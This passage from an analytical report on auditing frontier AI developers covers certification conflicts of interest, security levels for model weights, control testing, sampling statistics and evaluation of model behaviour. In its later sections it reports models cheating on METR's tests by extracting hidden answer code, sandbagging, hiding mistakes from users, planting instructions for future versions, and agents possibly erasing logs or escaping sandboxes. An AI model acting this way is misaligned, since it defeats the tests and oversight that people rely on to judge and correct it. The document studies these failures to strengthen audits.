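Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* identifies AIUC's combination of roles as the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high.

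AIUC also decides which firms can audit. Sensiba earned full accreditation by auditing Cresta, a customer service company, while AIUC observed. A company seeking a certificate chooses among the accredited firms and may well prefer a lenient one.

The process described in *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) contains another overlap. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's controls, helps the company fix them, and then tests the result. The help is useful, but it means AIUC tests a system it helped to improve. The outside auditor provides some protection. Schellman (2026), the auditor Sigman works for, says that it collects audit evidence, reports and gives guidance, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. The auditor can therefore check the paperwork independently, but AIUC produces the results that a customer would probably care about most.

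AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give. If AIUC certified an unreliable refund agent that then paid $2 million to fraudsters, AIUC could lose money on the claim and damage its reputation.

How much AIUC would lose depends on who bears the risk. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy, and the podcast mentions Lloyd's of London, so other companies may carry a good part of the loss. Those companies would then have their own reasons to want strict tests, but AIUC's incentive would be weaker than its founders suggest. The insurance argument is also weak for the harms that frontier audits are mainly about, because it works only for losses that a policy covers. A pandemic or an attack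 on a power grid would cost far more than any policy would pay, and most of the victims would have no policy at all.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Two of its staff also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal, so that paper's support for frontier auditing comes partly from people whose employer sells AI assurance. A standard for frontier developers should at least separate the body that writes the criteria from the firms that test against them.

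### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. They say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

AIUC-1 complements SOC 2 by adding tests for problems that SOC 2 wasn't written for, such as prompt injection, in which someone uses text that an agent reads to trick it into doing something it shouldn't. A hospital buying a scheduling agent would learn more from both reports than from either one alone.

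"Business risk" is a fair description because the pair mostly covers the risk to a company that buys or sells an agent. A frontier developer could pass both halves for its customer service agent while running an unreleased model in its research department with no monitoring. Companies can also choose whether to buy the pair, whereas the design above would require a developer to undergo any triggered module.

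So the joint offering could supply parts of a frontier audit. The SOC 2 half overlaps with the baseline's criteria on security and change control, and the AIUC-1 half has useful material for the modules on internal agents and harm to users. A reader could not learn from either half whether the developer kept the promises in its safety framework.

### Whether modules are worth the trouble

The best argument against requiring every audit to cover everything is that some requirements don't apply to some developers. A developer can't protect its weights from theft after publishing them, and one that keeps its weights secret doesn't need to study what strangers would do with them. With a single list, auditors of both companies would have to mark some questions "not applicable", and if they did that often enough, they might stop reading the questions.

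Cost also matters, especially for smaller laboratories. Sigman says that an AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. A specialist review of biological safeguards could easily take as long, and few people are qualified to do it. If every developer had to buy all six modules every year, those specialists would spend much of their time on models that don't need a biological review.

Separate modules also make the standard easier to revise. Tests for cyber capability may be out of date within three months, but the rules on board oversight aren't expected to change that often. A standard-setter could update the cyber tests each quarter and leave the baseline alone for a couple of years.

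The obvious danger is cherry-picking. If the developer chose its own modules, a company with a dangerous cyber model could take the one on harm to users, pass it, and advertise an independent safety audit. AIUC-1 has a version of this problem. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Sigman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which is reassuring, but it is a habit and a company could ignore it. (AIUC did offer the Financial Stability Board a definition of "AI agent", so it could presumably put one in its own standard.)

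Letting developers choose their modules freely would also make reports hard to compare. Six optional modules allow 64 combinations, against 16 for SOC 2's four optional categories. A buyer looking at three developers might find three different combinations with only the baseline in common. Triggers help a lot, because two developers in the same position have to take the same modules. They don't help when two audits use different editions of a module. AIUC suggests recording the version of the criteria in each assessment, and a frontier report should do that too. Otherwise a pass in January could look the same as a pass in October on a much harder test.

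Triggers are much less useful for risks that cross modules. Suppose the biology specialist finds that a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, and the specialist on agents finds that a research agent uses only approved tools. Both pass, but the approved tools include a literature search and an account with a chemical supplier, and nobody has asked what the agent would do if someone split the job into thirty harmless-looking orders. The Hugging Face intrusion also crossed modules, because it required hacking skill, badly isolated agents, and staff who let the test continue after an alert.

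Brundage and colleagues suggest that the audit ecosystem as a whole should cover everything, even if single audits don't. But no one hires an auditor for the whole ecosystem, so every firm could do its own part properly and still leave the gap. It would be better to make the lead auditor responsible for it. The baseline could require at least one exercise a year that combines two or more triggered modules, such as giving an internal agent a disguised biological task and seeing whether anyone notices. This would make the specialists talk to each other, though one exercise will miss most combinations.

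### Harms to civil rights

Most frontier proposals concentrate on catastrophes, and an audit limited to catastrophic risks would ignore a model that ranks job applicants lower because of their race. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". It cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

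The objection applies with some force to Illinois, whose audit deals only with single catastrophic incidents. A biased hiring model might deny 100,000 people a fair chance at a job without causing such an incident.

Discrimination laws already cover employers, who decide how to use the model, and an auditor at the developer can't see how thousands of customers have set up their hiring software. These points give the narrow scope some support, but the developer can still test whether its model scores identical CVs differently when only the name changes, and it is better placed than any customer to fix the model if it does.

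The design above therefore puts civil-rights harms in the module on harm to users, whose trigger any developer with a public product would meet. A company that sells only to businesses would not meet it, which seems wrong if the company markets its model for hiring, lending or housing, so the trigger should probably include those uses too. Where the module doesn't apply, the auditors should state on the first page of the report that they did not examine discrimination, since a reader could easily assume that "safety" includes it.

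### Sixty commitments

Suppose an auditor finds 60 commitments in a developer's safety framework. The baseline covers 38 of them. Another 14 belong to modules whose triggers the developer has met: five on biological and chemical misuse, four on cyber capability, three on internal agents and two on harm to users. The last eight are too vague to test, and the developer won't rewrite them.

| Audit | Commitments examined | Share of 60 |
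|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 38 | 63% |
| Baseline and harm to users | 40 | 67% |
| Baseline and all triggered modules | 52 | 87% |

If the developer could pick its own modules, it might choose the work in the middle row. Triggers require it to do the work in the last row.

The 87% coverage figure counts every commitment equally, however much danger each one addresses. If it appeared on the front of the report, readers would probably think the audit had dealt with 87% of the danger. A promise to update laptops within a week counts as much as a promise not to release a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The eight vague commitments are only 13% of the total, but one of them might be the promise to "pause development if risks become unacceptable", which could matter more than the other 59 together.

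The developer can also change its coverage percentage without changing what it does. If it rewrote five of its baseline commitments as 15 shorter ones, the total would rise to 70 and the full audit would cover 62 of them, or 89%. If it deleted the eight vague promises, coverage would rise to 100%, although the company would have promised less. A rival with ten easy commitments and none about biology could also claim 100%.

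The percentage also doesn't measure whether the developer kept its commitments. The developer could break 20 of the 52 that the auditor examined, and coverage would still be 87%.

Weighting commitments by importance would help in principle, but nobody has a good way to decide how many laptop updates equal one biological safeguard. The auditor would do better to print the eight vague commitments in full and list each module with its trigger and result. The counts are still useful for following one developer over time, as long as the auditor explains any change. If the number of vague commitments falls from eight to three next year, readers need to know whether the company rewrote the other five to make them testable or dropped them.

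## Testing the controls that carry over from information security

Much of the baseline consists of controls that accountants have tested for years, such as closing a departing employee's account or having a second person approve a change. Gomez and colleagues expect the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors to transfer well to these controls, with less need for expertise in frontier AI. But an auditor who reused a SOC 2 checklist without changes would miss the accounts on a frontier developer's network that belong to AI agents and the need to protect model weights, which a thief could copy once and use indefinitely.

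### RAND's five security levels

How much security a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
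| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the weight store, four independent layers |
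| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND considered only the theft of weights, not sabotage, and described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It also said SL5 was not yet possible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

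If a developer claims to be at SL3, an auditor can check whether it has the measures on RAND's list. The auditor can't confirm that those measures would stop a criminal syndicate, so the auditor should report only whether they are in place. Some of the measures need rewriting before auditors can check them consistently. For example, RAND's SL3 list includes attack exercises by an "elite" outside team with "substantial" funding, and two auditors could easily disagree about what both words mean.

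The most ambitious current use of the levels is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, so a developer could follow all of it and still lack ordinary protections.

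Developers' frameworks use the levels inconsistently. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI's framework did not set security controls at SL2, SL3 or SL4. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models that reach certain capabilities, but lets the company accept a different level that it judges adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. If every developer relied on that comparison, none would have to improve its security. An auditor would also struggle to check the comparison, because competitors keep their security arrangements secret.

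RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to research know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Measures that protect weights may do little to protect know-how, because someone can pass on a useful idea in a short conversation.

### The AI Controls Matrix and NIST's overlays

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls with instructions for auditors. Version 1.1 of its guidelines for companies that build models came out in June 2026. To check that models are developed securely, for example, the auditor interviews the people in charge, reads the policies, and obtains a list of every model the company developed or changed during the audit period. The auditor checks that list against records of training jobs, then picks some models and looks for evidence of the required tests.

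NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through overlays, each of which tailors the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In January, it circulated an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants (NIST, 2026). A separate volume for AI developers is due later. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping for developers that would connect the catalogue to NIST's existing guidance on secure development and misuse.

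NIST planned to publish the first two volumes for comment by June 2026. In October, the project's renamed web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its newest document. So an auditor starting work now can't rely on a finished NIST overlay for developers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is more useful for an audit today because it describes what the auditor should do. It still leaves much to professional judgement, such as whether twice a year is enough for something that must happen "regularly". NIST's overlays are written for companies that already have the controls NIST recommends for moderate-impact systems. That is a fairly low starting point for a frontier developer, since RAND's SL4 list calls for FedRAMP High, a strict US government standard for cloud services.

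Passing a NIST control doesn't automatically satisfy SOC 2 either. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* reports that the AICPA's mapping contains 385 pairs of SOC 2 criteria and related NIST controls. Open Security Architecture used AI models to produce its own ratings of the connections and kept only 135 of those pairs. An auditor can use either mapping to find evidence worth reading, but still has to decide whether that evidence meets the criterion.

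### Access management

SOC 2 auditors already check that staff log in securely, have only the permissions they need, and lose access when they leave. These controls apply unchanged to an AI developer's human employees.

AI agents need different treatment because they also hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. NIST applies least privilege to agents as well as people, so each gets only the access its work requires. It suggests separate identities for training systems, services that run models, and monitoring agents. If 50 agents share one key, no one can tell from the logs which of them opened a file. Quarterly access reviews like METR's would also miss an agent that ran for twenty minutes between reviews, so an agent's permissions should expire when its task ends.

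Weights need special permissions because most researchers have to run a model but few have to copy it. RAND recommends that at SL3 even authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights.

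Large model files are slow to steal if the developer limits the speed of outgoing connections. At one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives staff a chance to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this kind of limit very useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The auditor should list every person and program that can read the weights, then compare the list with staff records and the company's register of agents. With permission, the auditor can also try to copy a large dummy file using an ordinary researcher's account. The auditor should also search for forgotten copies of the weights, because one old checkpoint on a poorly protected server could make the other precautions useless.

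### Change management

METR's rule that a second person must approve each software change works just as well for an AI developer's ordinary software. The developer should also require this approval for training runs, because a training run can change a model's behavior far more than an edit to the surrounding code can.

Approving a training run is harder than approving a software change. A reviewer can read the altered lines of code, but nobody can compare two sets of weights and reliably tell how the model's behaviour will differ. When a run starts, the developer also doesn't know exactly what it will produce. The developer therefore needs one approval before training, covering the data, computing budget and stopping conditions, and another before anyone uses the resulting model.

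Smaller changes, such as a new system prompt, also need approval, and NIST warns similarly about minor configuration changes in predictive AI. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that developers digitally sign weights and checkpoints and verify them before deployment. A valid signature shows that nobody swapped or altered the file after signing, but not that the model is safe.

People can't approve each experiment individually when AI agents run a thousand overnight. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by dividing the network. Near the model weights, only tested and signed code can run, and nobody can write code interactively. Elsewhere, models can run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, but only on confined machines with limited privileges. An auditor would need to test the confinement, because the company has chosen not to review every experiment fully.

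For larger runs, the auditor can take the list of jobs from the system that schedules the chips and match each one to an approval. The auditor should also compare the approved settings with those actually used, because an approval for a two-week run on filtered data doesn't cover a six-week run on unfiltered data.

### Logging and monitoring

As in ordinary information security, the company needs to keep central logs, prevent staff from editing them, and have someone respond to alerts. The logs also need to record each command an AI agent runs, the tools it uses, and the person or program that started it, along with every time someone or something reads or copies the model weights.

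An agent with administrator permissions might be able to erase the logs of its own actions. RAND's SL4 measures include protecting monitoring logs in hardware, which would make this much harder. A cheaper first step is to send the logs to a system that no agent can change.

The auditor can look for gaps in logging by comparing the machines running models with the machines sending logs. The auditor can also test how staff respond by having a harmless account try to open a forbidden file at 3 a.m. and timing their response. AI systems will have to read many of the agents' transcripts, so the auditor should plant a few known problems and count how many those systems catch.

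### Test sandboxes

Companies often protect test systems less carefully than production systems because test systems usually contain no customer data. METR's SOC 2 report, for example, left developers' sandboxes out of scope. But at a frontier developer, a sandbox may contain the most dangerous model with its safeguards switched off, as happened before the Hugging Face intrusion. Such a sandbox needs controls at least as strict as those on the public product, including approval for changes, live monitoring, and on-call staff who can stop a test.

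An evaluation sandbox needs a conventional penetration test and also one in which the tester starts inside and tries to get out, using every service the model can reach. The company should repeat this test whenever it changes the network or adds a service, because either change may open a way out.

### Incident response

Severity ratings, on-call rotas, deadlines and practice drills all carry over from information security. Recovery is different because a developer can't make stolen weights stop working, whereas a company can restore files from a backup after a ransomware attack or change a lost password. The developer's plan therefore has to focus on interrupting a theft early and deciding in advance whom to warn about what the stolen model can do.

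If a model causes the incident, staff need to find every running copy and cancel its credentials. They should preserve the logs and the checkpoint before deleting anything, since investigators may need to reproduce the incident.

The auditor should choose serious alerts from the monitoring system and trace each one to a decision. Choosing from the incident file would miss the alerts that staff wrongly dismissed, which are often the most informative. Old tickets can't show whether the person on call now knows how to stop an agent and has permission to do so. The auditor could test this with an unannounced drill, starting a harmless agent with a suspicious-looking task.

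### Supplier management

Contracts, security questionnaires and yearly reviews of suppliers' SOC 2 reports carry over with little change. The Cloud Security Alliance adds a useful check that those reports cover the places where the company trains and runs models.

The reviews also have to cover test contractors and suppliers of training data. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like hardware from a supplier, because an attacker could hide something harmful in either. They propose holding new data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. But they acknowledge that current screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers. An auditor can therefore check that every dataset went through the staging area, but can't conclude from this that the data is clean.

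For suppliers that can access the weights or run the models, the auditor should inspect the contract, the technical permissions, and the latest test of the supplier's environment. If a supplier won't allow this, the report should name the supplier and describe what the auditor could not check.

### Staff vetting

Companies routinely check a new employee's identity, work history and criminal record, and the auditor can test these checks in the usual way. RAND's SL2 does not address malicious insiders, so a developer aiming for SL3 or above needs to do more than these routine checks. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with the strictest for people who have the most sensitive access. At the upper levels, the company would interview the employee and their references and verify what they say.

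It is unclear whether a private company can vet people well enough to resist a determined foreign government. An auditor can establish that the company completed its checks before granting access, but the checks may still miss a spy, which is one reason to require two people to approve sensitive operations. The auditor should sample checks on contractors and senior executives as well as engineers, since an exemption for the chief executive would be an obvious weakness.

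Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised AI models as insider threats, though their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned models. A developer can restrict and monitor an AI agent's access as it does for human staff, but it can't check the agent's references, so deciding how far to trust the agent requires evidence about its behaviour.

### Physical security

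Locks, guards, cameras and visitor logs carry over almost unchanged to AI data centres, because they protect a building regardless of what it holds. Good guarding matters more there because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of current commercial AI chips don't design the chips' security features to withstand physical attacks.

At SL5 the requirements start to resemble those for a government intelligence facility. Thiergart and colleagues want windowless rooms, shielding that blocks stray electronic signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open. An auditor shouldn't fail a developer that claims only SL2 for lacking these features, but should state the claimed level prominently.

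The auditor can walk through the site, compare door records with the list of authorised staff, and check that visitors had escorts. The visit has to include any rented data centres that hold the weights.

### Four ways to test one approval

Auditors have four main procedures for testing a control: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Suppose a developer has this rule:

> "Nobody may use a new model inside the company until the head of safety has read its test results and approved it in writing. The deployment software blocks any model without an approval."

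Inquiry means asking people how the control works. The auditor might ask the head of safety to explain the process, then separately ask two engineers what happens when the head of safety is on holiday. One of them might reveal something important, such as a shared password for emergencies. But people often describe the official rule instead of what they do, so inquiry is weak evidence on its own.

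In an observation test, the auditor watches the team deploy a model. This can show that the steps are possible and that staff understand them, but it shows much less about what staff do when no auditor is present.

Inspection means examining records. The auditor picks deployments from the deployment logs and looks for an approval dated before each one. An approval signed at 4 p.m. for a model that started running at 9 a.m. the same day is an exception. Starting from the logs matters because a sample taken from the folder of approvals would contain no unapproved deployments.

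In reperformance, the auditor repeats the control. The auditor could apply the company's written thresholds to the original test results and see whether the model should have passed. This might reveal that the head of safety approved a model that had failed, which an auditor checking only signatures and dates would miss. The auditor could also try to deploy a harmless dummy model without approval and see whether the software blocks it.

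The auditor first needs to know which deployments the rule covers. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google's framework requires an assessment of safeguards before external release and before "high-risk" internal use. For models that people could misuse, such as those that help with weapons, it requires the assessment only before external release. An auditor at Google would therefore need to examine how staff decide that an internal deployment isn't high-risk. Otherwise, the auditor could miss deployments that staff had classified wrongly.

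### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the logs list 10,000 internal deployments in a year, counting every new version and configuration. If the auditor picks *n* of them at random and finds an approval for each, some of the others may still lack one.

If *p* is the share of all deployments without approval, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

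(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be less than 5%.

| Random deployments checked, all approved | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Unapproved deployments at that rate | Chance of including one particular deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,129 | 0.25% |
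| 60 | 4.9% | 487 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 3% |

A sample of 25 with no missing approvals is therefore fairly weak evidence, since more than a tenth of all deployments could still lack approval. A sample of 300 with none missing suggests that, in routine practice, staff probably obtain approval at least 99% of the time. In a sample of 60, a single missing approval raises the upper bound on the share of deployments without approval from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

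As the last column shows, even 300 clean results are weak evidence that no single catastrophic lapse occurred. If one of the 10,000 deployments gave a dangerous model unrestricted internet access without approval, an auditor who checked 300 would have a 97% chance of missing it. The auditor would need to check 9,500 deployments to have a 95% chance of finding it. A failure rate of 0.01% would look excellent in the report, even though that one failure could matter more than the other 9,999 deployments combined.

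The formula also assumes that every deployment appears in the logs and that the auditor samples them at random. Someone who deliberately bypasses the approval system may also bypass the logs. A developer that selects the sample for the auditor could leave out deployments that would fail the test.

To look for serious lapses, the auditor should use a computer to match all 10,000 deployments to their approvals, which is often easier than reading 300 by hand. The auditor should also closely examine every deployment of the most capable models. If the software is supposed to block unapproved models, the auditor needs to know who can switch off the block and whether anyone did during the year. These tests can find many lapses that a random sample would miss, but they can't find a deployment that left no record.

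### Which controls carry over

| Control | Transfers | Transfers with changes | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access management | Secure login and closing leavers' accounts | Separate identities for agents, and limits on copying weights | Quarterly reviews as the main check on short-lived agents |
| Change management | A second person's approval of software changes | Approval before a training run and again before use | Line-by-line review, when the change is to weights |
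| Logging and monitoring | Central logs that staff can't edit | Records of agents' actions and every read of the weights | Relying on people to read everything |
| Test sandboxes | Approval for changes to the network | Tests that start inside and try to get out | Lighter controls because there is no customer data |
| Incident response | Rotas, deadlines and drills | Finding and stopping every copy of a model | Restoring a backup as the remedy for theft |
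| Supplier management | Contracts and yearly reviews | Screening training data and checking test contractors | Carving out a supplier that holds the weights |
| Staff vetting | Checks before hiring | Deeper checks for people with access to weights | Background checks as a way to vet AI agents |
| Physical security | Locks, guards and visitor logs | Shielding and two-person rules at the highest levels | Nothing significant |

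## Gathering evidence about how models behave

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still miss a danger if its tests of the model are poor. Confirming that the developer kept those promises therefore establishes less than confirming, for example, that a company closed a departing employee's account. A closed account keeps that person out, which is most of what matters in that case.

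OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured them. It paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. An auditor who had checked only whether the team completed the original evaluations would have missed these failures.

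Developers make three main claims about their models' behaviour, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How an auditor can check it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A serious attempt to get its best performance | Repeat the tests nearest the threshold, and have outsiders try to raise the score | Anyone getting the model to perform above the threshold |
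| Its safeguards resist misuse | Attacks by skilled testers on the complete product | Rerun old attacks and commission new ones | A repeatable way round the safeguards |
| It stays within its authorised scope | Records of real use, and tests that give it a chance to overstep | Search the records, and count how many planted violations the monitors catch | A serious violation, or signs that it behaves well only in tests |

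### Showing that a model lacks a capability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that weak elicitation made it look less capable than it is. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and several attempts.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. One attempt will usually fail, but with ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Someone who stole the model could easily try ten times, so a test with one attempt is poor evidence about what they could do.

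Refusals also lower scores. A model that declines to answer a question about hacking gets no marks, even if it could answer correctly. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to both the final version and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. Comparing two such versions can help testers tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's findings for each model, including evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

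An auditor can start by repeating some of the developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, because small changes in wording can affect the score. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so if the developer reports 55% on a 200-question test and the auditor gets 58%, the difference could easily be chance.

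But a flawed test can still mislead however many times it is repeated. The Forum gives the example of cybersecurity exercises that may measure puzzle-solving instead of real offensive ability. One simple check is to run the test on a model already known to have the ability. If that model also fails, the test can't support a claim about the new model.

The auditor should then hire outsiders to try to beat the developer's score. If they have two weeks and the same model and raise the score from 40% to 70%, the developer's elicitation was weak, and another team might get it even higher. If they only reach 42%, the developer's claim is more believable. The criteria should fix the outsiders' time, budget and tools in advance, since nobody can measure whether a team "tried hard". Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics instead of just validating the company's.

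Contaminated benchmarks cause the opposite error. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, so that the model can reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. This error is fairly safe when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, because it makes the model look more capable. It is much worse in a test of refusals, because a model trained on the test's 500 requests might refuse all of them but comply when they are reworded. To detect contamination, the auditor can write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. A model that gets 95% on the published set and 70% on the new one was probably trained on the published set.

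Developers may also propose capability measures that outsiders can't reproduce. In December 2026, OpenAI suggested industry-wide capability limits based on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An auditor with access to the same text could recalculate one company's figures, but a shared limit would require every company to use the same text and method.

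### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's capability as a "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It records how consistently the model finishes each one, then calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

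In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

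| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide, with a top nearly 900 times its bottom. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, less than a fivefold difference.

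None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding the answer key, which is weak evidence of programming ability, though it might be evidence of hacking ability. Excluding the tasks where the model cheated gives an accurate score only if it would have done about as well on them honestly as it did on the others, which nobody knows.

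METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is sensible, but a successful measurement would have been much better evidence. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was testing, and METR couldn't tell from the long-term trend whether this model departed from it.

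In an audit, the scoring rule should be fixed before anyone runs the test. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the limit by the first rule and over it by the other two. A developer that could choose the rule afterwards could avoid adding the safeguards by choosing the first. The auditor should also report the results under the other rules, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

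The criteria also need to state whether a limit applies to the estimate or to the top of its interval, because an estimate of 11.3 hours is below a 24-hour limit even if the interval extends to 40 hours. They should define when a test has failed to produce a result. For example, if cheating affects more than a fifth of the long tasks, the auditor could report that the test did not measure the model, and the developer would have to act as if the model had crossed the limit.

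### Showing that safeguards resist misuse

Safeguards include the model's refusals, the filters around it and the staff who review suspicious accounts, so testers have to attack them all together. They should also record how much effort they made, because readers otherwise can't tell whether testers who found no way through had tried for an afternoon or a year.

Suppose ten experts each spend 40 hours attacking a product and find nothing. If successful attacks occur at a steady average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above three per 400 hours, because at that rate the chance of finding none is about 5%. A hostile team of the same size and skill might therefore still find three ways through in a week. If 100,000 members of the public tried for an hour each at that rate, they would find 750. Most of them would be less skilled than the experts, but a skilled minority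 could still succeed.

The severity of a safeguard failure also depends on what the testers got out of the model. A vague answer that anyone could find in a textbook is a minor failure, while working instructions for a beginner would be a serious one. Specialists should grade the answers without knowing whether they came from the protected product or from a copy without safeguards. If both sets of answers are useless, the test shows that the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work.

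A product that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so the test needs legitimate questions too, perhaps from medical students. Otherwise a developer could pass with a very strict filter and loosen it a month later when customers complain.

The auditor can check the developer's results by rerunning attacks that worked on earlier versions, then bringing in testers who choose their own methods. The auditor can also have someone attack the product from an ordinary account, without warning the monitoring staff, and see whether anyone notices.

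An auditor would report one bad answer in thousands of attempts as an exception. If a method repeatedly produced bad answers to many kinds of request, it would overturn the claim that the safeguards work, and the developer should assume that other people will find it. People keep inventing new attacks, so a conclusion about safeguards should also expire, perhaps three months after the test.

### Showing that a model stays within its authorised scope

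A model's authorised scope is what it has permission to do. An agent fixing a software bug might be allowed to edit one project's files and run its tests, but not to contact outside websites. The developer has to write these limits down before an auditor can check whether the agent stays within them.

Tests can create situations that rarely come up in ordinary work. For example, a tester could leave a password where an agent will find it, tell the agent not to use it, and assign a task that would go faster with the password. But auditors also need records of real use, because testers can't think of everything an agent might do. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes models that hid mistakes from users, inserted instructions for future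 versions of themselves, and uploaded files to the internet to create citations.

OpenAI warned that these reports describe individual cases and don't show how often models misbehave. ITPro reports that, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if he is right, calculating a rate of misbehavior from that count would require knowing how many times the models ran and how many violations went unnoticed.

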